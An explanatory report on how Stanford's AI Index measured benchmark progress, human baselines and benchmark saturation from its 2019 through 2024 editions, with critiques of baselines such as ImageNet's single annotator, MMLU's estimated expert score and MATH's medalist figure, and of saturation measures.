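# How the AI Index tracked benchmark progress and saturation, 2019 to 2024

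## What the AI Index measures and where its human baselines come from

The AI Index is an annual report on trends in artificial intelligence. Stanford University has published it since 2017, in recent years through its Institute for Human-Centered AI. It is intended for policymakers, journalists, executives, researchers and the general public. Its chapter on technical performance collects the best scores that AI systems have reached on standard tests and, for many of those tests, gives a human score for comparison.

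A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The state of the art is the best score anyone has reported on it by a given date. The AI Index's staff mostly gather results that other people have published, rather than running the tests themselves, and plot the best one for each date or year. In an appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, the staff describe how they did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They went through research papers and dated each result by the day the paper first appeared online. For papers from 2014 onward, they counted only single models and left out groups of models that vote together. For a benchmark of questions about images, the organizers supplied the results. For other benchmarks, the staff relied on Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with their software and kept tables of top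 scores until it closed in 2025. Its operators scraped some of those scores from other sites and entered others by hand, and users contributed many more, choosing whatever interested them.

The sources had not changed much three years later. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists the data sources for 20 benchmarks: six from Papers with Code, seven from the benchmarks' own leaderboards and seven from the papers that introduced them. A line on one of these charts therefore tracks the best system at the time, which may be far ahead of the typical one. The scores also often come from the systems' own developers. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams, nine of the ten models in the 2024 chart have an asterisk, which means the model's authors supplied the result.

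### How the scores work

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right, so 43 out of 50 is 86%. On ImageNet, a system has to pick the right label for a photograph from 1,000 categories, and it ranks its guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, while top-5 accuracy gives credit if the right label is among the first five. If the photograph shows a letter opener and the system's ranking begins with screwdriver, ballpoint pen, letter opener, the system gets credit under top-5 but not under top-1. The error rate is the share it gets wrong, so a top-5 error of 5.1% means a top-5 accuracy of 94.9%.

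Some tests, such as the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, use the F1 score to give partial credit. The answer in SQuAD is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article, and a system may find only part of it. Precision (P) is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, recall (R) is the share of the correct answer's words that the system found, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer is "late September 2018" and the system gives "September 2018", then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

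A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates strong systems. If three leading models score 98.1%, 98.3% and 98.4%, and about 1% of the answer key is wrong, ranking them reveals little. Scores can also stop rising because a task is hard, which the 2024 AI Index distinguishes from saturation in a footnote. For example, if the best systems have been stuck at 40% on a test for years, their scores have stagnated below the ceiling.

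### Who the humans were

The Index's charts usually show the human baseline as a horizontal line with a number beside it. The line looks much the same from chart to chart, but the people whose performance it represents vary, and on one major benchmark it doesn't represent any actual group of people.

The human baseline for ImageNet is one person's error rate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the source of the figure, calls this annotator A1. After practicing on 500 images, A1 labeled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first paper to report a lower machine error, A1 used a special interface that showed 13 example images for each category. The two main causes of human error were the difficulty of telling similar categories apart and not knowing that a category existed.

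A second annotator, A2, labeled 258 images and got 12.0% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, the system that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, had an error of 6.8% on A1's images and 5.8% on A2's, so it did somewhat worse than A1 but made about half as many mistakes as A2. The same paper estimates, based on 204 images, that an "optimistic" human annotator would have an error of 2.4%. The Index adopted A1's 5.1% as its human baseline and therefore dates the point when machines surpassed humans to 2015. With A2 as the baseline, that point would have come by 2014, and with the optimistic annotator it would have come after 2015.

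The human baseline for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2019, comes from majority votes. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) first practiced on up to 30 examples, and the researchers screened them using the median worker's practice score as the cutoff. They then collected five answers for each test item and took the majority answer, which gave an average score of 89.8 across the tasks. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the hard questions, so the true gain is smaller, but the baseline is probably still higher than a typical crowdworker would score alone.

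The scoring rule of VQA (visual question answering) has the opposite effect. *VQA* (2015) introduced a benchmark of free-form questions about images, each answered by ten people. An answer earns min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of those ten people who gave it. Full credit therefore requires three people, as *Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures* (2020) states for the later version of the benchmark. If five people call a wall "white", two "tan", two "off-white" and one "beige", then "white" earns 1, "tan" and "off-white" earn 0.67 each, and "beige" earns 0.33. An eleventh person from the same crowd would score 0.80 on average, even though nobody misread the picture.

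The 2021 AI Index gives a human baseline of 80.8% for VQA, which is close to the figure in the invented wall example. A system that always gave the most common answer to the wall question would score 1 on it. A machine can therefore pass the human baseline on VQA by predicting the most common wording more reliably than any one person does, without being any better at recognizing what is in the images.

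The human baselines for SQuAD are F1 scores of 91.2 for the first version and 89.5 for the second. The 2021 edition attributes them to a group of people who read Wikipedia articles and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The questions cannot have been multiple-choice, because SQuAD's answers are passages of text, as the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) had stated.

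The AI Index's human baseline for MMLU is an estimate of expert accuracy that was never measured on the test itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report that crowdworkers with no special training got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They estimated expert accuracy from scores on real exams of the kind that the questions came from. For example, MMLU's professional medicine section uses practice questions for the US medical licensing exams, on which a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets about 87% right. Where they could find no such statistic, they made "an educated guess". Their overall estimate was 89.8%, the figure on the Index's chart, which matches SuperGLUE's human baseline by coincidence.

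The 89.8% baseline describes a hypothetical panel of specialists, each near the top of a different field. Hardly anyone is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and college chemistry at once. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed the baseline, with 90.0%, but its lead of 0.2 percentage points was surely smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses behind the baseline.

The human baseline for MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, comes from six university students. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave them 20 randomly chosen problems and one hour to solve them, with all calculation by hand. A doctoral student in computer science who does not much like mathematics solved 8. The others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold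 medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and missed the other two problems only because of small arithmetic errors.

The Index's human baseline for MATH is 90%, from a score of 18 out of 20. The six students averaged 72%. Twenty problems are also a very small sample, so someone who solves 18 of them might have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, using the usual 95% interval. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison "rough but informative" and added that an expert with enough time should in theory reach 100%.

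The 2024 AI Index gives two sets of human scores for GPQA, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer. In the text, PhD-level experts score 65% in their own fields and nonexperts score about 34%. The chart on the same page, which its title limits to the benchmark's "main set" of 448 questions, shows 72.5% and 30.5%. The figures in the text most likely come from a larger pool, from which GPQA's makers then dropped questions that experts could not agree on or that nonexperts found easy. Dropping those questions would raise the expert score and lower the nonexpert score, which matches the difference between the two sets. If this explanation is right, the higher expert figure is partly a product of selection, because the experts' own answers helped decide which questions stayed in.

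### Criticism, and the Index's own warnings

*Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which measured human performance again on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, noted that the methods behind earlier human figures "vary substantially". *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which reported the first result to beat A1 on ImageNet, cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

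The fullest critique of human baselines on language tests is *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. It examined how the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD were obtained, and argued that the comparison with machines was too flawed to support claims of superhuman ability. SuperGLUE's setup alone gives reason to doubt the comparison. Crowdworkers labeled only a sample of each test set, while systems were scored on all of it. The workers also had at most 30 practice examples, whereas a system may train on thousands.

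In a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues extended the complaint to AI evaluation as a whole, arguing that human baselines need rigor and transparency. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, cites their paper. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, gives an idea of what that would involve. Under it, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. By these criteria, the MATH baseline is small but fairly well documented. MMLU's expert figure does not meet the first criterion because nobody took the test to produce it.

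Some newer benchmarks use several groups of people. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark with problems ranging from olympiad to research level, does not treat any single kind of expert as representative of human ability. It gave 79 problems to five teams of five people. A team of mathematics majors with some olympiad experience did best, ahead of the team with olympiad gold medalists and the team whose members held doctorates. Only one AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, solved more problems than all five teams combined. Under the older practice of testing one plausible-looking expert, the human baseline could have varied widely depending on who was chosen.

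Better baselines would not always make the machines look worse. Machines would have passed humans sooner if the baseline had been A2's error rate on ImageNet or the six-student average on MATH, and later if it had been the optimistic annotator or a medalist with unlimited time. The weak baselines therefore make the date on which machines pass humans unreliable, along with any headline about machines beating people. They don't affect the AI scores themselves, so a rise from 60% to 90% on a fixed test is the same size whichever humans set the baseline.

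The AI Index itself acknowledged many of these limitations. The 2019 edition noted that ImageNet's human baseline came from a single person and was "not representative" of a large population. It also said that disagreement, paraphrase and spelling errors lower the human score on VQA, and that SuperGLUE's baseline came from crowdworkers. Above a list of human-level milestones, it warned that it was "important not to over-interpret these results", since success at a narrow task does not indicate ability at other tasks. The 2021 edition identified the ImageNet annotator as a Stanford graduate student and called the figure "a very rough baseline". It also noted that a higher average on SuperGLUE did not mean a higher score on each of its tasks.

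The 2024 AI Index has no such notes beside its main comparison of humans and machines, a single chart covering nine benchmarks. The chart shows each year's best AI score as a percentage of the human baseline, which is drawn as one line at 100% for all nine. The footnotes explain what a benchmark is and how the scaling works, but not whose scores make up the baseline. The scaling makes the choice of human matter more, because every AI score is divided by the baseline. The best MATH score of 2023 was 84.3%, which is 94% of the medalist's result and so just short of human level. The same score would be 118% of the six students' average and 211% of the doctoral student's result.

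## The 2019 to 2022 editions: vision and language tests are passed

AI systems had passed the human baseline on ImageNet four years before the 2019 edition of the AI Index appeared, and by then they were passing human baselines on one language test after another. The table shows the best scores in that edition, in the 2021 edition and in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). A dash means no figure was printed. ImageNet's human baseline is for top-5 accuracy, so it does not apply to the top-1 scores here.

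| Test | Human baseline | 2019 edition | 2021 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1, extra training data | – | – | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet top-1, no extra data | – | – | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.2 | 95 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5 | 90 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| VQA | 80.8 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Visual Commonsense Reasoning | 85 | – | 70.5 | 72.0 |

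### 2019: tests solved as fast as researchers could write them

GLUE is a set of nine language tasks released in May 2018. Two concern a single sentence (for example, whether it is acceptable English), three concern whether two sentences are similar or paraphrase each other, and four concern whether one statement follows from another. According to the 2019 AI Index, the best system passed the score of non-expert humans in June 2019, 13 months after GLUE's release.

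Language models had little room left to improve on GLUE, so its makers released the harder SuperGLUE in May 2019. The best system then scored nearly 20 points below people, according to *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, an article on the technology news site VentureBeat. Within five months, Google's language model T5 had scored 88.9, less than one point below the human baseline.

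SQuAD, a reading test on Wikipedia articles, had a similar history. Version 1.1 has over 100,000 questions, all with answers in the text. Version 2.0 adds more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and a system has to recognize them and decline to answer. The best score took 25 months to pass the human baseline on version 1.1 (August 2016 to September 2018) and 10 months on version 2.0 (May 2018 to March 2019), according to the 2021 AI Index. Version 2.0 was supposed to be harder, but it was only four months old when systems passed the human baseline on version 1.1, so researchers could probably reuse many of the methods that had just worked.

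Models took longer to match people on VQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. The best score rose from 55.4% in 2015 to 75.3% in 2019, still 5.5 percentage points below the human score. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech and Facebook, told the AI Index that there had been "no silver bullet", only steady improvements from several research communities.

The staff asked Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University had developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, what these results meant. Bowman said that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up", and that the field had never been in a remotely similar position. But Bowman also said that nobody had yet solved language understanding in a satisfying way, that current methods had clear weaknesses, and that researchers lacked clear and fair ways to quantify them. The staff added that a successful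 model might exploit statistical patterns in a dataset, and might do well on some tasks while reasoning badly on others.

Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor emeritus who chaired the Index's steering committee, made a similar point in an interview with VentureBeat (2019). He called the benchmarks highly specialized and said that "as soon as you go out of domain, the performance drops dramatically". For instance, a system can learn the habits of SQuAD's question writers and then fail on questions written by someone else. A high SQuAD score is therefore weaker evidence of general reading ability than of performance on SQuAD itself.

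The 2019 chapter closes with open questions about measurement, including how to weigh the parts of a test that combines many tasks and how to measure tasks on which there is no progress at all. Many benchmarks exist because developers can already build systems that partly solve them, so a collection of popular benchmarks tends to overstate how widely AI is advancing. The same chapter includes an example of this problem, the Omniglot Challenge, which is a set of five tasks about learning new concepts, originally from handwritten characters. In three years researchers had made notable progress on one of them, recognizing a new character from a single example, and less on the others. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, said that a single number could not capture progress on it.

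### The SuperGLUE forecast

The 2019 edition also includes a forecast of whether a single language model would average at least 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020. The staff posed this question with Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. When the edition went to press, the question had received 127 predictions, with a median probability of 90%.

The answer was no. The question's page, *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), shows that it resolved on May 3, 2020, with a final community prediction of 85% from 74 forecasters. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since an event with a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. But recent progress could have misled them, because the gap between machines and people had shrunk from nearly 20 points to less than one in five months, and 90 was just over a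 point away. Scores then rose much more slowly. The chart of record scores in the 2021 AI Index has no points between January and December 2020.

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Microsoft model that, on December 29, 2020, became the first single model to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. The 90.3 on the Index's chart came about a week later from an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. The Index's staff had left ensembles out on ImageNet. So although the chart crosses 90 around January 2021, DeBERTa had still not met the forecast's condition of a single model. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2, but Google had not yet explained how it worked, so it is unclear whether it would have counted.

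Forecasters later made the opposite mistake. In August 2020, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus users for a date, and the community settled on March 11, 2021, which was ten weeks too late. They did better on a third question (Metaculus, 2020), which asked for the best SuperGLUE score as of mid-June 2021. They forecast 90.5, and the result was 90.4. The top score was barely changing by then, which made it much easier to predict.

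### What it meant to pass SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE's overall score is the average of eight task scores, and He and colleagues report each one. The table compares human scores with those of the DeBERTa ensemble. Three tasks have two metrics each, which the table averages, as the overall score does.

| Task | What the system must do | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
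| CB | Judge whether a claim inside a text holds true | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each possible answer to a question true or false | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in missing words in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.5 |
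| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. The ensemble's lead of half a point depends on MultiRC, where it beat people by 9 points. Without MultiRC, people would have averaged 93.1 on the other seven tasks and the ensemble 92.3. The human score on MultiRC is low partly because one of its two metrics gives credit for a question only if every answer option is marked correctly, which people managed just 51.9% of the time. The choice of tasks and the equal weight on each therefore decided who was ahead, which is the weighting problem from the 2019 edition.

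He and colleagues called the result a milestone but wrote that their model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration. Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress, and that no successor was coming soon.

### 2021: flattening vision scores and a new kind of language model

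The 2021 AI Index reported that vision scores were starting to flatten on some of the largest benchmarks and that researchers needed to agree on harder ones. It also reported that language systems were improving so quickly that they were becoming too advanced for the existing tests. It said SuperGLUE might need harder tasks or a replacement, as GLUE had.

ImageNet was the main vision example. In January 2021, a Google Brain model trained with extra pictures reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with about 60% for the best system at the end of 2012. The best system trained without extra pictures scored 86.5%. Researchers sometimes take these pictures from Instagram and other social media. Top-5 accuracy with extra data was 98.8%, which left very little room for improvement.

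Simply making ImageNet bigger would have made it more expensive to use, so researchers built smaller companion datasets to look for weaknesses. The staff described three:

- ImageNet-A (for "adversarial") consists of natural photographs that classifiers persistently get wrong, such as a butterfly on a carpet with a similar texture.
- ImageNet-C applies 75 kinds of visual corruption to ordinary ImageNet pictures, including fog, pixelation and changes in brightness.
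- ImageNet-R (for "rendition") has 30,000 illustrations of 200 ImageNet categories, to see whether a system that learned from photographs can recognize drawings.

All three test whether performance drops outside the original domain, as Shoham had complained. The staff planned to wait a couple of years for enough results to draw a chart, and the 2022 edition's technical chapter still has no section on these tests.

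The best speech recognition system got only 1.4% of words wrong on the clearer recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and the staff suggested that harder tests might be necessary. They also reported a Stanford study of speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On recorded interviews, the services averaged 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers. The systems were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that near-perfect transcription of audiobooks did not carry over to ordinary conversation.

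Systems such as T5 and DeBERTa reached their SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning, which means extra training on examples of the task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt many tasks without this training, given no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or a handful (few-shot). Across 42 benchmarks it averaged 42.6%, 51.0% and 57.4% respectively. It beat fine-tuned systems on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD 2.0.

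The staff expected new benchmarks designed for zero-shot and few-shot learning, but warned that these would be hard to build because developers kept discovering abilities that nobody had planned to test, such as producing a website from a description. Older benchmarks are a slightly poor fit for a model like GPT-3, because a fine-tuned score shows how well a system can learn one task from many examples. A few-shot score is closer to measuring the ability that He and colleagues said their own model lacked. The 2022 edition's technical chapter has no section on few-shot tests either.

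### 2022: extra data and logic questions

Progress on most of the older benchmarks had almost stopped by the end of 2021. In a year, the best SQuAD scores had risen by 0.3 points on version 1.1 and 0.2 on version 2.0. ImageNet's top-1 record had risen by 0.7 percentage points, and its top-5 record had reached 99.0%. The 2022 AI Index said that if a system is right 98 or 99 times out of 100, "there is only so much higher you can go". It called for harder tests of language understanding after SuperGLUE reached 91.0, and of human pose estimation (locating joints in a picture of a person) after the best system got 99.5% of the points right on one dataset. The best VQA score, by contrast, rose by 3.4 percentage points, more than in either of the previous two years, and ended one point short of the human baseline.

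The chapter's first highlight was that the best system on nine of ten benchmarks had trained on extra data, which the staff observed favored private companies with access to vast datasets. The chapter covers many more than ten benchmarks. The ten appear to be those whose charts show separate results with and without extra data, and the one exception is a test of summarizing scientific papers. The advantage was often modest. It was 3.1 percentage points on ImageNet, 2.4 on a test of detecting objects and 1.9 on one of labeling street scenes. Still, part of the rise in record scores may come from larger collections of pictures and text rather than from better methods, and a university group without such collections could improve its methods and not appear on the chart.

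Another highlight was that AI had "not mastered complex language tasks, yet". The evidence included a test of abductive inference, which means choosing the most plausible explanation for incomplete facts. For example, if Jenny comes home to a mess and remembers leaving a window open, a burglary is a reasonable guess. People scored 92.9% and the best system scored 91.9%. The gap had been 9 percentage points in 2019, so AI was about to match people on this test too.

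ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, looked more promising. The 2022 edition describes the questions as coming from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American and Canadian law schools. The best system got 91.8% of the "easy" questions right and 69.3% of the "hard" ones. The edition concluded that language models could handle straightforward reading but had more trouble when it also required logical reasoning.

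The labels are misleading, however, because they are not based on how hard people find the questions. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took the questions in *ReClor* from the business-school exam GMAT as well as the LSAT. They gave five language models only the four answer options, without the passage or the question, and trained each model four times from different random starting points. If any of the five picked the right option all four times, the question went into the easy set. Guessing would succeed four times in a row on only 0.39% of questions (0.25⁴), but 440 of the 1,000 test questions qualified. The wording of the options was giving the answer away. For example, correct options were slightly longer on average, and some words appeared in them unusually often.

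A high score on the easy set may therefore reflect these clues as much as reading ability. The hard set is the better test of reasoning, and the best system's score of 69.3% on it was about level with that of graduate students. Yu and colleagues gave ten students ten questions each, and the students correctly answered 24 of 42 easy questions (57.1%) and 39 of 58 hard ones (67.2%). With so few questions, the students' true rate on the hard set could be anywhere from about 54% to 78%. The 2022 edition gives no human score for ReClor, and without one, 69.3% looks like a failure. Systems did still have plenty of room to improve, because Yu and colleagues had excluded ambiguous questions and put the ceiling at 100%.

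### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) tests systems with questions about movie scenes, such as why one person is pointing at another. The system picks one of four answers and then one of four reasons for it, and it gets credit only if both are right. Random guessing would score about 6%, and a system that is right 85% of the time at each step would score only about 72% if its errors were independent.

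The best score rose from 44 in 2018 to 70.5 in 2020, but only to 72.0 by the end of 2021, against a human baseline of 85. The 2022 AI Index called the improvements "increasingly marginal" and suggested that significant progress might require new techniques. It reported the same slowdown on a test of finding when an activity starts and ends in a long video, where the best score was 44.7%.

Scores on SQuAD 1.1 and VCR had both stopped rising, but for different reasons. SQuAD 1.1 had levelled off at 95.7, well above its human baseline, because there was hardly any room left to improve. VCR had stalled 13 points below human performance and 28 points below a perfect score. A better system would still have scored noticeably higher on VCR, so there was no reason to replace the test.

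The best VCR score began rising again, from 72.0 to 81.6 by 2023, but remained below the human baseline. The 9.6-point gain was more than twice what any system could still have gained on SQuAD 1.1. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a summary of the 2024 edition's chapter, lists visual commonsense reasoning among the tasks on which AI trails people.

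## The 2023 and 2024 editions: the Index declares benchmarks saturated

Until 2023, the AI Index had mostly reported flat scores one test at a time. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* made a general claim, listing "performance saturation on traditional benchmarks" as the first highlight of its technical chapter. It said that yearly gains on many tests were marginal and that tests were saturating faster than before.

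### The evidence in 2023

ImageNet was again the main example. Its top-1 record rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022, to 91.0%, after a rise of 27.7 points over the decade. A one-page feature compares 23 tests. On 16 of them, the best score improved by less than 5% from 2021 to 2022. The median gain was 4% over that year and 42.4% since the tests began.

These percentages are relative changes, which tend to shrink as scores rise. Going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 10%, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of only 5.6%, even though the second gain halves the errors. In an extreme case, the best error rate on VoxCeleb, a test of matching voices to speakers, fell from 0.42% to 0.14% in 2022, which removed two-thirds of the mistakes but added only 0.28 percentage points of accuracy. Small gains near the top of a scale show that a test has little room left, but the systems may still be improving.

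Some of the 23 tests had plenty of room for improvement. The best score on Celeb-DF, a test of spotting faked videos of celebrities, was 78 out of 100. The best score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, was 75.2%, and it rose to 90.0% a year later.

The staff had, however, already removed some of the tests with the least improvement, including both versions of SQuAD, because nobody had posted a new record on them. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), steering committee member Vanessa Parli explained that the team had analyzed about 50 benchmarks and kept just over 20, leaving some out because scores had barely improved. The median gain across all the benchmarks the team analyzed was therefore probably below 4%.

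The chapter gives no figures for its claim that benchmarks were saturating faster, and the dates in earlier editions give it mixed support. Systems passed the human score faster on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, but took longer on SuperGLUE (about 20 months) than on GLUE (13). A benchmark can also remain unsaturated after systems pass the human score, since strong systems may still score far apart above it.

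### What Parli wanted instead, and BIG-bench and HELM

Parli complained mainly that high scores did not match people's experience of the tools. ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks, she told Stanford HAI, but it gave wrong answers, said things its users did not want and was hard to interact with. Image generators produced sexist pictures. Most benchmarks test a single goal, and Parli asked for ones that would show the tradeoffs between accuracy and bias or toxicity. She added that numbers could not capture everything that matters.

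She also said that systems could not do much better than the "80-90% accuracy" they had reached on most benchmarks. That range is too low to be a general ceiling, as MMLU results showed the next year. Her stronger argument doesn't depend on a ceiling, because a test of accuracy alone would miss sexist pictures even if the best system scored 50%.

The 2023 AI Index presents two new collections of tests as the research community's response to saturation. BIG-bench, which 442 authors from 132 institutions released in June 2022, has 204 tasks on subjects including linguistics, childhood development, physics, software and social bias. A developer can't easily tune a model to so many different tasks. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers released that November, tests models on many scenarios under common standards. It scores them on accuracy and on other measures,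 including fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness (whether a model copes with altered inputs). This broader scoring is much closer to what Parli had in mind, and HELM was the example she gave.

The 2024 edition made limited use of BIG-bench and HELM. Its technical chapter has no section on BIG-bench, and its HELM section uses a lighter version with ten scenarios. All ten scores measure whether an answer is correct or close to a reference answer, and none measures bias or toxicity. The headline figure is a "mean win rate", roughly the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins. GPT-4 led with 0.96. A win rate can still rank models when they all score highly, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison. It also would not change if every model improved equally, so it is a poor way to track progress over time.

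The 2024 chapter addresses Parli's other concerns better, with two tests of false statements by language models and a leaderboard on which the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers.

### 2024: old tests out, new tests in

In 2024 the staff acted on the claim by dropping 19 of the 23 tests from the 2023 feature. Only MMLU and Visual Commonsense Reasoning still had sections of their own. A table in the 2024 AI Index lists 15 of the dropped tests, including ImageNet, SuperGLUE, VQA and aNLI (choosing the most plausible explanation), and a footnote names the other four. The table shows no improvement since 2022 on 12 of the 15. The other three had gained 0.23% (labeling street scenes), 1.54% (ImageNet) and 1.90% (outlining polyps in medical images).

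The AI Index added 18 tests, mainly to cover coding, advanced reasoning and agents, which earlier editions had neglected. Thirteen dated from 2023 and five from 2021, according to the edition's table.

ImageNet's 1.54% improvement, applied to the previous record of 91.0%, gives a new record of about 92.4%, a rise of 1.4 percentage points. This rise came in the year before the staff dropped ImageNet as saturated, and it was about 14 times the rise in the year that had served as the main example of saturation. The best system's errors fell by about 16%. ImageNet was certainly close to its ceiling, but that ceiling was above 91.0%.

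Nearness to the ceiling can't have been the only criterion, either. Two of the "new" tests, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems), already had top scores of 97% and 96.3%. One of the dropped tests, SST-5, in which systems grade the sentiment of movie-review sentences on a five-step scale, had a top score of only 59.8%. Nobody has shown that the ceiling for SST-5 is 60%, though it is probably well below 100% because readers disagree about whether a sentence is positive or very positive.

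The edition's explanation of flat scores is more careful than its highlights suggest. In the main text, the staff write that flat scores indicate "either a plateau in AI capabilities or a shift among researchers" toward harder problems. Neither is saturation in the sense that a test leaves little room for higher scores, which is the sense used in the footnote that separates saturation from stagnation.

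A general plateau is the weaker of the two explanations in the main text, because MMLU's record rose by 14.8 percentage points in the same year. A shift of attention is much more plausible, since a lab with a new chatbot had little reason to test it on labeling street scenes. If so, the flat line on an old test reflects researchers' interests and is only weak evidence of what AI could do.

### Independent studies of saturation

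A line may also be flat because someone set a record and the record-keepers missed it. The best evidence on this comes from *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which used Papers with Code, the public database behind many of the AI Index's scores. To check how complete the database was, Ott and colleagues took 20 datasets, drew a random sample of 365 papers that cited them, and found that 14 had set a record when they appeared. Scaled up to all 7,595 papers in the pool, that implies about 291 record-setting papers, of which the database had 95, about a third.

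The estimate is based on only 14 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Coverage is probably better for famous tests such as ImageNet. The AI Index's staff also searched the literature themselves for the 2023 edition. Still, an entry of "no improvement" for a less popular test is weak evidence that nobody improved on it.

The main part of the study covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. About half had results from fewer than three points in time, so there was no trend to study. Ott and colleagues kept the score histories with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, and had a program sort them into three groups by shape:

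- 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The last group is a reason not to read too much into a flat line. The sorting also doesn't separate saturation from stagnation below the ceiling, because the program first rescaled every history to run from 0 to 1, so a test that flattened at 60% looks the same as one that flattened at 99%. Ott and colleagues therefore wrote that the curves could have flattened because of a real ceiling, a lack of technical progress or a lack of interest.

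*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a benchmark is saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition doesn't use human scores, because models that have passed people may still differ clearly from one another. The study covers 60 text-only tests, many of them taken from developers' own reports on their models.

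Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], where n is the number of test questions
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and near 0 when the gap is comparatively large. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Then SE is about 0.04, R is about 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation.

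By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. These counts depend heavily on how the uncertainty is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n so that very large tests would not dominate. In the example above, dividing by n makes the uncertainty ten times smaller, and the index drops from 0.78 to practically zero. When the researchers compared the two versions, the ranking of the tests hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The study is therefore better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are.

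The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition. If the top five models on the same test scored between 40% and 41%, the index would be 0.98, even though the test would be far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high value can occur at low scores. Some of the 29 may therefore be cases of stagnation.

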